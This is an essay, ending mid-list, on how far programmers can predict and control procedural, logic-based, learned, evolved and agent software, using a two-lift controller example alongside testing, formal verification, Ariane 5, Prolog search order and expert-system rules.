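# How far programmers can predict and control learned and evolved software

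## What does it mean to predict and control a program?

A computer program determines how a machine responds to its inputs. Programmers still write programs by hand, step by step, but they also make software in other ways. They state rules and leave a search procedure to apply them, train neural networks on examples, evolve programs through repeated variation and selection, and build agents that act without a person approving each action. The methods differ in how much the programmer decides in advance and how much anyone can learn about the software before using it.

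Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that the programmer loses control step by step, in roughly this order. He was mainly interested in responsibility, and thought that nobody can justly be blamed for what a machine does if nobody controls it. But his claim about control is technical, and whether it is right doesn't depend on one's view of blame. Testing it requires defining "control" and "prediction", because each can mean several things.

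### Two lifts and ten floors

An invented example helps to keep those things apart, and it will return throughout. A building has ten floors and two lifts, and one piece of software, the controller, runs both. It receives the button presses and the positions of the lifts, and it sends commands to the motors and the doors. The owner wants the following:

- Rule D (doors): no lift moves with its doors open.
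- Rule S (service): a lift answers every call in the end.
- Goal W (waiting): the average wait is short.

Rule D is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. Any breach occurs at a definite moment that an observer can point to. Rule S is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. In *Defining liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined liveness and showed that every property of a program's runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The owner needs both sorts because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A controller that never moves a lift, for example, keeps rule D.

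No finite observation can refute a liveness property. A passenger who has waited an hour has not yet seen a breach of rule S, since the lift may still come. If the owner adds a deadline, such as "within five minutes", the rule becomes a safety property, because anyone with a stopwatch can detect a breach. Goal W concerns an average over many journeys, so no single journey can violate it, and it stays vague until somebody specifies a target number and the traffic it applies to.

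### What a programmer may control, and what anyone may know

A programmer may control a program's execution order, its outputs, and its failure modes. Execution order is the sequence in which the program's steps run, such as whether the lift controller reads the door sensor before or after it starts the motor. The controller's outputs are the commands it sends to the motors and doors for a given pattern of lit buttons. Failure modes are the ways the system can go wrong. When a position sensor fails, for example, one controller stops the lift, while another keeps it moving without position data. A programmer can have some of this control without the rest. She may be unable to predict which lift will answer a call but still be able to ensure that both lifts stop if a sensor fails.

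Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's *Dependability and its Threats* defines a service failure as the event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. This happens either because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. For example, if the owner writes down rule D but forgets to add that the doors must stay shut between floors, a controller could stop between floors and open the doors while still complying with the specification.

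Knowledge about a program can also be a prediction, a guarantee or a frequency. A prediction is knowledge of what a given run will do, for example that lift 1 will go to floor 7 when these buttons are lit. A guarantee is knowledge of what no run will do. A frequency is knowledge of how often something happens, for example that one journey in ten thousand involves a wait of more than three minutes.

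Having one of these does not give you the others. If the controller chooses at random which lift answers a call, nobody can predict which lift will come. But if the program contains only one instruction that starts a motor and only one that opens a door, and each runs only after a working check on the other, then rule D holds in every run, whichever lift is chosen. Conversely, an engineer can predict a million runs correctly by simulating each of them and still have no guarantee about the next pattern of buttons. Matthias writes in a footnote that 97% of lifts operating within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible. He is right that it is no guarantee, but the footnote does not address whether such a frequency is good enough to put a machine into service.

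### Deterministic programs can still surprise

A program is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and the starting state are the same. The author of a deterministic program may still fail to predict its output, because she has to work out what her instructions imply. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered a variant of her claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", mostly because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect, or had done it carelessly. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that a mind which holds a fact also holds all the consequences of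 that fact.

This seems to conflict with another of Turing's points, that a digital computer's initial state and inputs are enough to predict all its future states. This holds because the computer is, to a good approximation, a machine that jumps between definite states. Turing compared this with Laplace's idea that a complete description of the universe would allow anyone to calculate its future. He thought prediction was more practicable for a computer, since small errors in the description do not grow. His example was a wheel with three positions, whose behaviour fits in a tiny table, but the computer at Manchester had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> states.

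The lift controller is modest beside that, but it is already too big for a table. There are 38 buttons (ten in each lift and eighteen on the landings), each lit or unlit. Each lift is at one of ten floors, has its doors open or shut, and is going up, going down or standing. That makes

2<sup>38</sup> × 10<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> ≈ 10<sup>15</sup>

combinations. At a million per second, it would take more than thirty years to go through them, and this counts single moments only, without the order in which people press the buttons.

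How much someone can predict about a program also depends on what information they have. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Turing could have patiently worked out the answers himself because he had the program. Someone with a copy of the program and its full starting state can even predict the result without understanding the program, by running the copy. But they cannot predict what the lifts will do tomorrow morning, because the passengers have not yet pressed the buttons. Particular runs are normally unpredictable for any program that takes its inputs from the world, whether or not it learns. People who have needed assurance about such programs have therefore looked for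 guarantees and frequencies instead of predictions of single runs.

### Specification, testing and proof

Guaranteeing a program's behaviour requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Goal W is at present only a wish. Rule D is close to being a specification, though an engineer would still have to say how many millimetres of gap make a door "open".

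Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging the results. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys research on the difficulty of judging them. A test oracle is whatever decides whether the result of a test is correct. The survey defines it formally as a partial function from sequences of stimuli and observations to true or false. The function is partial because an oracle may give no verdict on some tests. An oracle can also be wrong. It is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, but in general no oracle is both.

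For a program that squares its input, the oracle is trivial, since the output must equal the input times itself. Rule D is nearly as easy to check: a tester can put one sensor on the door and another on the motor, and raise an alarm if both report at once. Goal W is harder. A forty-second wait for a passenger on floor 6 may not be a mistake, because any other choice might have made three other people wait longer. Barr and colleagues describe what testers do when no full specification exists. They can count obvious faults such as crashes, compare the program with an earlier version, or use metamorphic testing, which checks known relations between the results of different runs. For example, a tester could swap the positions of two identical lifts in an idle building and check that the wait for the next call stays the same. When none of these methods is adequate, a person has to judge the result,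 which is slow and expensive. Learned software often has this problem, because people often train a neural network when they cannot write down what the right answer is. They have examples of right answers, which serve as an oracle for those cases but don't settle what the program should do in others.

Even with a perfect oracle, a program can have too many possible inputs to test. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knows which ones, so its users want all of them to be right. Dijkstra therefore remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay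 *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for small cases. If a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can in principle try every one, and then the tests are a proof. Usually there are far too many inputs to do this. Dijkstra concluded that to show convincingly that a mechanism is correct, one has to use its internal structure rather than treat it as a black box, looking only at what goes in and what comes out.

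Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification for every permitted input. One of Dijkstra's examples is a short program fragment that works on two numbers, *r* and *d*, and begins with 0 ≤ *r* < *d*. The fragment halves *d* and then, if *d* ≤ *r*, subtracts *d* from *r*. The claim to be proved is that 0 ≤ *r* < *d* still holds afterwards.

- After the halving, *r* is less than twice the new *d*, so 0 ≤ *r* < 2*d*.
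- If *d* ≤ *r*, the program subtracts *d*, and since *r* lay between *d* and 2*d* it now lies between 0 and *d*.
- If *d* > *r*, the program does nothing further, and 0 ≤ *r* < *d* is true already.

This proof covers every pair of numbers at once, which no amount of testing could do, but proofs are laborious. Dijkstra went on to prove a simple search loop correct and admitted that the "pomp and length" of that proof infuriated him. He did not suggest that programmers should write one for every loop.

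A proof also covers only the program as written. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine working as designed gives a false answer. Abstract machines, by definition, cannot have errors of functioning. In a real lift, a stuck relay can break rule D even if the proof about the controller is correct.

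### Five kinds of software

The same lift controller could come into being in any of these ways.

- In a procedural program a person writes out the steps and their order: if lift 1 is idle and nearer than lift 2, send lift 1. The machine obeys the instructions in the order in which they stand, except where an instruction orders a jump to another place.
- A logic program consists of facts ("lift 1 stands at floor 3") and rules ("an idle lift can take a call"), from which a built-in search procedure derives answers. The programmer does not write down the order of the search.
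- A neural network, or connectionist software, is a fixed formula with many adjustable numbers, the weights. Button presses and lift positions go in, the formula multiplies and combines them, and a command comes out. Training on examples sets the weights, by changing them little by little to reduce the gap between the actual and the desired output.
- Genetic programming produces programs by repeated variation and selection. A computer generates many small lift programs, runs each in a simulated building, and keeps and recombines the ones with the best scores. The score is the fitness function, and for goal W it could be the average wait. The older genetic algorithm works the same way but breeds a solution instead of a program, for instance a string of "left" and "right" that leads through one particular maze.
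- An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions in an environment without a person approving each one. Its inside can be of various sorts. A belief-desire-intention agent (BDI agent) picks from a library of hand-written plans according to its beliefs and goals, and in a language-model agent a large language model chooses the next action.

"Agent" is the only term in this list that describes what people let software do, rather than how it comes about. By this definition, the lift controller is an agent no matter how somebody built it.

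### Matthias's sequence of lost control

Matthias starts with the coder, who enters every statement of a procedural program herself and has full control over it. At any moment she can inspect the machine's memory and determine the precise extent of the program. She can add, remove or replace single statements, and she can explain how the algorithm works in a way that an observer can follow and check. Any errors are hers, and she can always find, isolate and fix them. Programmers have less control in all the later cases Matthias considers.

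In logic programming, the programmer no longer specifies the flow of control. A run-time system searches for deductions from the axioms and rules, and the programmer does not always know how it searches. Matthias does not think this is a big problem, because the facts and rules remain readable and anyone can check and correct them. Turing had made a similar observation about machines that reason by logical rules. At each stage the rules permit many steps, and the choice among them determines whether the reasoner is brilliant or "footling", but not whether its reasoning is sound.

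Neural networks also lack readable symbols. They have a matrix of weights instead, possibly very large, that nobody can interpret directly. The trainer can find out what the network has learned only by presenting test patterns and watching the output. She cannot look up the information stored in the network or see what is missing from it, and Matthias thinks the second limitation is more important.

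In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from the results of its own actions, so training and use are no longer separate. Matthias is referring to systems that keep learning while in use, such as a lift controller that adapts to the traffic in its building. The system's behaviour may therefore change after an engineer has checked it. Matthias adds that errors are unavoidable in such systems.

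Genetic programming puts a layer of machine-made code between the programmer and her product. The designer of a neural network still decides its architecture and what its inputs and outputs mean, and the user of a genetic algorithm still defines the alphabet used to encode its solutions. According to Matthias, the programmer loses "even this minimal amount of control" in genetic programming.

The last step is agents, which act out of their maker's sight. If a program that indexes the internet or steers a space vehicle goes wrong, its creator may not learn of it until much later and may be unable to intervene. Matthias describes a steady progression in which the programmer changes from a coder into a "creator of software organisms" and loses influence to the environment in which the machine operates. The following sections compare each of these steps with the evidence.

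Turing's remarks suggest that the coder has less control than Matthias grants her and the trainer has more. When programs were tiny, Turing wrote that the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment of the computation, and that she can achieve it "only with a struggle". He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, yet able to some extent to predict its behaviour. The word "steady" is also doubtful, because the steps remove different things, and a later step can restore what an earlier one removed. For example, an evolved program is again text in a programming language, which a person can at least try to read.

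Matthias's own lift example shows why the kind of knowledge matters. A learning lift system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias says the manufacturer could not have predicted this, though it might have been able to prove that the algorithm eventually converges to the best overall waiting time. Under the rules of the smaller building, rule D held because no lift moved with its doors open. If the lift did come in the end, rule S held too, and the average wait may have been excellent. The manufacturer could not predict this one run, but on a busy enough morning the maker of a hand-written controller could not have predicted it either. The executive needed a guarantee that no call waits longer than some fixed time, and the example leaves open whether a learning system could have come with one.

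## How far can a hand-written program be predicted?

Matthias writes that the procedural programmer controls the machine's behaviour "in every single detail". This is nearly true of a small program in the sense that she wrote every statement in it, but she may not know what the statements will do together. Her control is strongest over the order in which they execute.

### From written order to execution order

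Lee (2006), in *The Problem with Threads*, gives a compact account of the simplest case. Treat everything in the machine, including the inputs still to come, as one string of bits, *b*. A program *p* is a numbered list of instructions, each of which turns one string into another. A control function *c* takes the current string and gives the number of the next instruction. Then

*b*<sub>n+1</sub> = *p*(*c*(*b*<sub>n</sub>))(*b*<sub>n</sub>)

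Running a program means finding which instruction comes next, applying it, and repeating. The program and the starting string determine the entire run. Two programs are equivalent if they halt from the same starting strings and produce the same result for each, so a programmer can swap one routine for a faster equivalent and know the result stays the same.

A programming language may still leave some of the order open. In C, a function call can contain several expressions, and the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) may evaluate them in any order. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 52 kinds of such unspecified behaviour in the 1999 standard for C, and 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting a signed integer overflow, which leave a program with no defined meaning. If a lift programmer puts "read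 the door sensor" and "start the motor" into the same function call, the compiler determines which happens first. If she knows about this, she can set the order herself by putting them in separate statements.

### Testing the lift controller and proving rule D

Trying all of the lift controller's combinations at a million a second would take about 31 years. A faster computer would be of limited help, because each added lift greatly multiplies the number of combinations. Each lift has 60 possible conditions (ten floors, three motions, two door positions) and ten buttons of its own, so a third lift would multiply the count by 60 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 61,440 and increase the time to about 1.9 million years.

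Rule D, that no lift moves with its doors open, nevertheless has a proof of a few lines. Suppose that for each lift the program stores whether the door is open or shut and whether the motor is on or off, and that only four instructions change these values:

- Start: if the door is shut, switch the motor on.
- Stop: switch the motor off.
- Open: if the motor is off, open the door.
- Close: shut the door.

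The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the beginning and that every step of the program keeps true. The invariant here is "the door is shut or the motor is off". It holds at the beginning because the lift begins with its door shut and its motor off. Every step then keeps it true. Start has an effect only when the door is shut, and it leaves the door shut. Open has an effect only when the motor is off, and it leaves the motor off. Stop leaves the motor off, and Close leaves the door shut. The invariant therefore holds after any number of steps.

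The proof doesn't depend on buttons or floors, so it also covers forty lifts and any sequence of button presses. But it covers only the values that the program stores, not the real doors and motors, and it assumes that each instruction, including its check, runs without interruption.

### Threads and interrupts

A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others and shares their memory. Suppose the programmer uses one thread to control the motor and another to control the door. The lift is standing still with its door shut. Start has two steps, checking the door (M1) and switching the motor on (M2). Open also has two, checking the motor (D1) and opening the door (D2). Each thread keeps its own steps in order, but the machine can interleave the four steps in six ways. If one thread finishes before the other begins (M1 M2 D1 D2, or D1 D2 M1 M2), the second check fails and nothing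 bad happens. In the other four orders, both checks succeed before either action, and the lift ends up moving with its door open.

An interrupt can cause the same error in a single-threaded program. It is a hardware signal, for example from a door button, that makes the processor suspend its current work, run a short routine and then resume. If the signal arrives between M1 and M2 and the routine opens the door, the main program then starts the motor based on an outdated check.

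In Lee's formula, *p* becomes *p*<sub>i</sub>, where *i* is 1 or 2 at each step and the program's text doesn't determine which. He concludes that threads leave no useful theory of equivalence, because two routines that are interchangeable on their own may behave differently when a third runs alongside them. The number of possible orders also grows quickly with the number of steps. Two threads of twenty steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and tests cover only the orders that happen to occur when they run.

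Programmers usually fix this with a lock, which makes one thread wait while another holds it. If Start and Open each run under the same lock, the proof of rule D is valid again. But locks can cause deadlock, in which two threads each wait for a lock that the other holds. A deadlocked controller may still satisfy rule D while no lift answers a call.

Lee's own group had this problem with Ptolemy II, a modelling program whose core it began writing in early 2000 using threads and locks. The group, with help from concurrency experts, reviewed the design and the code. It also wrote tests that ran all of the code, though not in every possible order. Many people used the program, and nobody saw a problem until it deadlocked on 26 April 2004.

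Lee conjectured that most multithreaded programs were full of such bugs, which would surface once multicore processors became common, and he feared that computers would become "nearly unusable". Multicore processors are now common and computers still work, so he was too pessimistic. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined 555 bug reports for four systems that run across several machines and attributed only 24 to threads. They add that people often under-report bugs of this kind.

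Lee proposes building programs from deterministic parts and adding nondeterminism only where the programmer wants it. Engineers have used one language that works this way, Lustre, for safety-critical aircraft control software. A procedural programmer who uses threads loses much of her control over the flow of execution, but she can regain it without giving up procedural programming. This complicates Matthias's sequence, in which the programmer first loses that control when she turns to logic programming.

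### What no general method can decide

No tool can determine, for every program, whether it is correct. The basic result is from 1936, when Turing proved that no general method can solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program C that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H predicts that the program stops, C loops forever, and if H predicts that it runs forever, C stops. When C runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts C will do. H is wrong in either case, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct, so H cannot exist.

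In 1953, Henry Rice published a much more general result about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of this kind.

Rule D can serve as an example. For any program P and input *x*, a programmer can build a lift controller that first runs P on *x* while the lifts stand still, then drives a lift with its doors open if P stops. This controller breaks rule D if and only if P stops on *x*. A method for checking rule D in every possible controller could therefore be used to solve the halting problem.

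These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they don't affect the proof of rule D above, which was easy because the programmer had confined doors and motors to four simple instructions. In practice, a verification tool may need a person's help with the proof, or may fail to verify some correct programs. The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. The obstacle is then time, such as the 31 years mentioned above. The theorems apply to all programs, whether or not they were written by hand.

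### What verification has achieved

The best-known proof about a working program concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls all other programs' access to memory and the processor. The proof, which an Australian team published in 2009, shows that seL4's 8,700 lines of C always follow a precise specification of how the kernel should behave. This implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and seL4's 600 lines of assembly code are correct.

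This is about as close as anyone has come to knowing "every single detail", and it took a great deal of work. Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone (2009), in *Experience Report*, put the proof at more than 150,000 lines, or about 17 for each line of C. According to slides by NICTA (2009), the institute behind the project, the first C version took two weeks to write. Verifying the kernel took twelve person-years, and developing the formal frameworks for it took ten more. The team also barred its programmers from using several features of C, including "goto" jumps and side effects inside expressions, and designed the kernel to limit the points at which one activity could interrupt another. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, estimates that it could repeat the whole project in less than ten person-years. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified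 Deployed Software Systems*, report that people still disagree considerably about how practical such proofs are for ordinary software.

The work uncovered many errors that testing had missed. Trustworthy Systems counts 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and early student projects had found only 16. The NICTA slides also list about 150 bugs in the design and about 150 in the specification. People write specifications too, and make mistakes in them. The seL4 project still runs functional tests, partly because the proof assumes that some of the kernel's code is correct.

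The seL4 proof assumed, among other things, that the compiler was correct, but compilers often have bugs. Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for them with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour, so each test program had only one legitimate result, and any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. This method would miss an error that all the compilers shared.

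Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. One version of the widely used compiler GCC, for example, mistranslated a five-line function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. Adding random programs to the compilers' existing tests hardly raised code coverage, even though they exposed bugs that the existing tests had missed.

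Matthias objects to genetic programming because it puts machine-generated code between the programmer and her product. A compiler does that too, and most procedural programmers have relied on one for decades. But a compiler translates a program she wrote, so there is at least a definite answer to whether its output is correct.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved most of its translation correct. Csmith also found faults in it. Six were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover, and two others arose because the developers' formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Partly in response, the main developer extended the proof to more of the compiler. In about six CPU-years of testing, Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in the early 2011 version, though they found such errors in every other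 compiler they tested. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later cautioned that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are correct.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for the same sort of gap in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all of them research prototypes. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
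|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when only part of one came |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carried out duplicate requests could still pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the proving program had in fact crashed |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the machines agree on shared data, even though protocols are notoriously hard to implement and Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs during more than eight months of work. They counted 12 protocol bugs from a single year in the four unverified systems, but they warn against comparing bug totals because those systems are larger and have many more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs after that search is decent evidence that the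 proofs prevented such bugs. Their explanation is that a proved component can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake and a gap in the specification or the verification tool lets that mistake through.

### The assumption that destroyed Ariane 5

An assumption can be wrong without anybody having made a slip in the code. On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

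1. Two identical units measured the rocket's attitude and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket.
2. One routine in this software aligned the unit before lift-off. It had no use in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an old requirement for Ariane 4.
3. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number was too large.
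4. The failed conversion shut the unit's processor down, as the specification required. The backup unit, running the same software, had just shut down for the same reason.
5. The main computer interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limit. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

Engineers knew that conversions of this type could fail. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload down and partly because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

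The code was correct by its specification, which required the shutdown, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board still called the failure a software design error. A proof that the conversion never overflowed would have needed an upper limit on horizontal velocity. With Ariane 4's limit, the proof could well have succeeded, and Ariane 5 would still have been lost. The Board found that a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's planned flight would have exposed the problem.

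The investigation also supports part of what Matthias says about the coder. Investigators recovered both units, read out their memory, compared it with the source code and reproduced the failure in simulation. The Board started work on 13 June and dated its report 19 July, so with the source code available, it took about five weeks to trace the loss of the rocket to a single conversion.

### Bugs that went unnoticed for decades

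Matthias writes that errors in a hand-written program can "always be identified, isolated and fixed". Findings from 2026 give some idea of how long identifying them can take. The AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. VentureBeat adds that auditors had reviewed the OpenBSD code and that fuzzers, programs that try large numbers of random inputs, had run against it. Two network packets could crash a server. The search that found the bug cost about $20,000. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* also mentions a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program.

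Anthropic was describing its own product, and the blog flyingpenguin disputes its account. The blog argues that the company wrongly credited Mythos with finding a 17-year-old bug that the operating system FreeBSD had already patched. The dispute is over who found the bug and when, but the blog gives the same figure for the bug's age, which is what matters here.

OpenBSD's source code is public, so for 27 years anyone could have read the faulty lines. The programmers could read all the code and still missed one of its consequences, much as Turing said people do. Long use did not reveal the bug either, because ordinary traffic rarely if ever contains the two packets that trigger it. Attackers look for such inputs, so decades of smooth running are weak evidence of what a program will do under attack. Once the bug was known, OpenBSD's developers corrected the code, as Matthias says a coder can.

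## What is lost when the machine chooses the order of steps?

In a logic program, the built-in search procedure chooses the order of the steps. Matthias writes that the flow of control in such a system "should, ideally, be of no interest to the programmer".

Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming, gave the best-known statement of this ideal in *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979). He divided a program into logic, the knowledge it uses to solve a problem, and control, the strategy for applying that knowledge. The logic determines which answers are correct, and Kowalski argued that changing the control affects only the program's efficiency. If so, a programmer can concentrate on the logic and leave the order of steps to the machine. In practice, though, a program can fail to give any answer if its steps run in the wrong order.

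### How Prolog searches for answers

Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, shows how this happens. Suppose a building has one-way corridors from a to b and from b to c. A programmer records them as two facts, edge(a, b) and edge(b, c), and then defines what it means for a path to lead from X to Y:

```
path(X, Y) :- path(X, Z), edge(Z, Y).
path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. So there is a path from X to Y if there is a path from X to some Z and a corridor from Z to Y, or if a corridor leads straight from X to Y. Each fact or rule is called a clause. The query path(a, Y) is a request for every place reachable from a.

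Prolog treats the query as a goal to prove. It tries the clauses for a goal from top to bottom and proves each clause's conditions from left to right. When a goal fails, Prolog backtracks. It returns to the latest point where it had another clause to try, undoes everything since then, and tries that clause.

For path(a, Y), Prolog starts with the upper clause, which gives it the new goal path(a, Z). This is the same goal with a different variable name, so Prolog keeps applying the upper clause and never looks at a corridor. The query returns no answer and runs until the machine is out of memory.

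Suppose the programmer swaps the two clauses. Prolog now finds b through the direct corridor and then c through the recursive clause (the one that mentions path on both sides). After that it searches forever, because it can always apply the recursive clause once more. Someone who wants only one answer may never notice. But a program that searches for a path from a to a place with no corridor leading to it will hang.

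The usual solution is to put the corridor first inside the recursive clause as well:

```
path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Z), path(Z, Y).
```

Each recursive step now starts one corridor further along. Prolog finds b and c and stops, since no corridor leaves c. This works on any finite graph without cycles. If the building gets a corridor from c back to a, Prolog lists b, c, a, b, c, a forever.

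All these versions have the same logical meaning, that someone can get from X to Y through one or more corridors. According to *Logic and Logic Programming* (1992), Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand showed in 1930 that every logical truth has a formal proof. In every version there is a very short proof that a path exists from a to b, but when the recursive clause comes first, Prolog's search never reaches that proof.

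Prolog always searches in the same published order, so Matthias's point that the programmer may not know how the search proceeds need not apply to it. But a programmer who hasn't learned that order may write a correct definition that never produces an answer.

### When the order changes the answer

Prolog also has features that make the answers themselves depend on the search. The cut, written "!", commits Prolog to the choices it has made since it entered a clause, so it tries no further clauses for that goal. A lift programmer might use it like this:

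```
answers(Floor, lift1) :- nearer(lift1, Floor), !.
answers(Floor, lift2).
```

She means that lift 1 answers if it is nearer, and otherwise lift 2 does. Suppose lift 1 is nearer to floor 7. The query answers(7, L) gives lift 1, and the cut keeps Prolog from trying lift 2. But the query answers(7, lift2) also succeeds. Prolog skips the clause for lift 1 because the names don't match, so it never reaches the cut. A controller that used both forms of query could send both lifts. The clause for lift 2 on its own means that lift 2 answers every call, so a reader has to know about the cut in the other clause to see what the programmer intended.

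Negation as failure means that Prolog treats a statement as false when it searches for a proof and finds none. This makes sense for a complete timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. It is dangerous for rule D, that no lift moves with its doors open. If a programmer writes "a lift may move if its door is not open" and a broken wire stops the sensor from reporting an open door, Prolog finds no proof that the door is open and lets the lift move. The rule "a lift may move if its door is shut" requires a report that the door is shut, so the lift stays where it is. Both rules are clear to read, and a reviewer could easily approve either.

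The order of conditions matters here too. Suppose lift 1's door is open and lift 2's is shut. The query "L is a lift, and L's door is not open" correctly gives lift 2. Reversing the conditions keeps the logical content the same, but Prolog then evaluates "L's door is not open" before L has a value. It searches for any open door and finds lift 1's, so the whole query fails.

### Languages that free the programmer from the order

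These problems come from Prolog's search method and features, and other languages avoid many of them. Datalog looks like Prolog, but its clauses can contain only simple names and variables, not nested structures, and every variable in a rule's conclusion must also occur in its conditions. A typical Datalog system starts from the known facts, applies all the rules, adds any new facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. With three places there can be at most nine path facts, so the system must stop, even if the corridors form a cycle. The order of clauses and conditions doesn't affect the result. Datalog always terminates because it cannot express every computation, and versions that add unrestricted arithmetic can lose that guarantee of termination.

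Tabling brings some of this security to Prolog. The system stores each goal and the answers it has found so far. When the same goal comes up again during its own proof, the system uses the stored answers instead of starting over. With tabling, even the version of path that never returned gives b and c and then stops. Programmers usually turn it on with one extra line. Tabling doesn't help when a program keeps generating new goals, for example by counting upwards without limit.

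In answer set programming, a solver looks for complete, consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. Suppose a program has the rules "send lift 1 if lift 2 is not sent" and "send lift 2 if lift 1 is not sent". Ordinary Prolog loops on these rules because evaluating each one requires evaluating the other first. An answer set solver finds two answer sets, one for each lift. The programmer can add a constraint that excludes any set in which a lift moves with its door open. The order of the rules does not affect which answer sets exist, and if the domain is finite, the search eventually ends, though it may take far too long.

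Rules can still interact badly in such a language. If no other rule establishes *p*, the rule "*p* if not *p*" leaves the whole program without an answer set, even if the other rules would have one on their own.

### Expert systems and the thousands of rules in XCON

An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge in the form of if-then rules. Many work forwards from known facts. In each cycle, the rule engine finds all the rules whose conditions hold, picks one, carries it out and updates the facts. The standard method of picking in OPS5, a rule language from around 1980, was to skip any rule that had already run on the same facts, then favour rules that matched the newest facts, and then those with more conditions. A BDI agent has to make a similar choice when several of its plans fit.

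Suppose a lift controller has the rules "if floor 6 has a call and a lift is idle, send it to floor 6" and "if there is a smoke alarm and a lift is idle, send it to the ground floor". If the alarm comes first and the call second, OPS5 sends the lift to floor 6, because it favours rules that match newer facts. Neither rule has a condition about the order of the signals. The programmer can add "and there is no smoke alarm" to the rule about calls, but she has to remember to do the same for every other rule that might compete with the alarm rule.

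XCON is a larger example. The Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check customers' computer orders, add missing parts and work out where each component should go. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen studied it in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987). In seven years XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules, and its developers changed roughly half of them every year. It still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change. The company responded by rewriting it in a new language, RIME, which let developers state the order of problem-solving more explicitly. This gave them back some of the control over execution that they had lost with rule-based programming.

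Software can also look for faults in the rules themselves. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described an early checker in 1982, for a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment. Such tools typically look for the following:

- **Contradictory rules**, whose conditions can hold together although their conclusions cannot. The rules about the call and the smoke alarm are an example if there is only one idle lift. To detect this, the checker needs to know that a lift can't go to two floors at once, and a person has to supply that fact.
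- **Redundant rules**, which add nothing. "An idle lift may take a call" makes "an idle, empty lift may take a call" superfluous. This is harmless until somebody tightens one of the rules and forgets the other.
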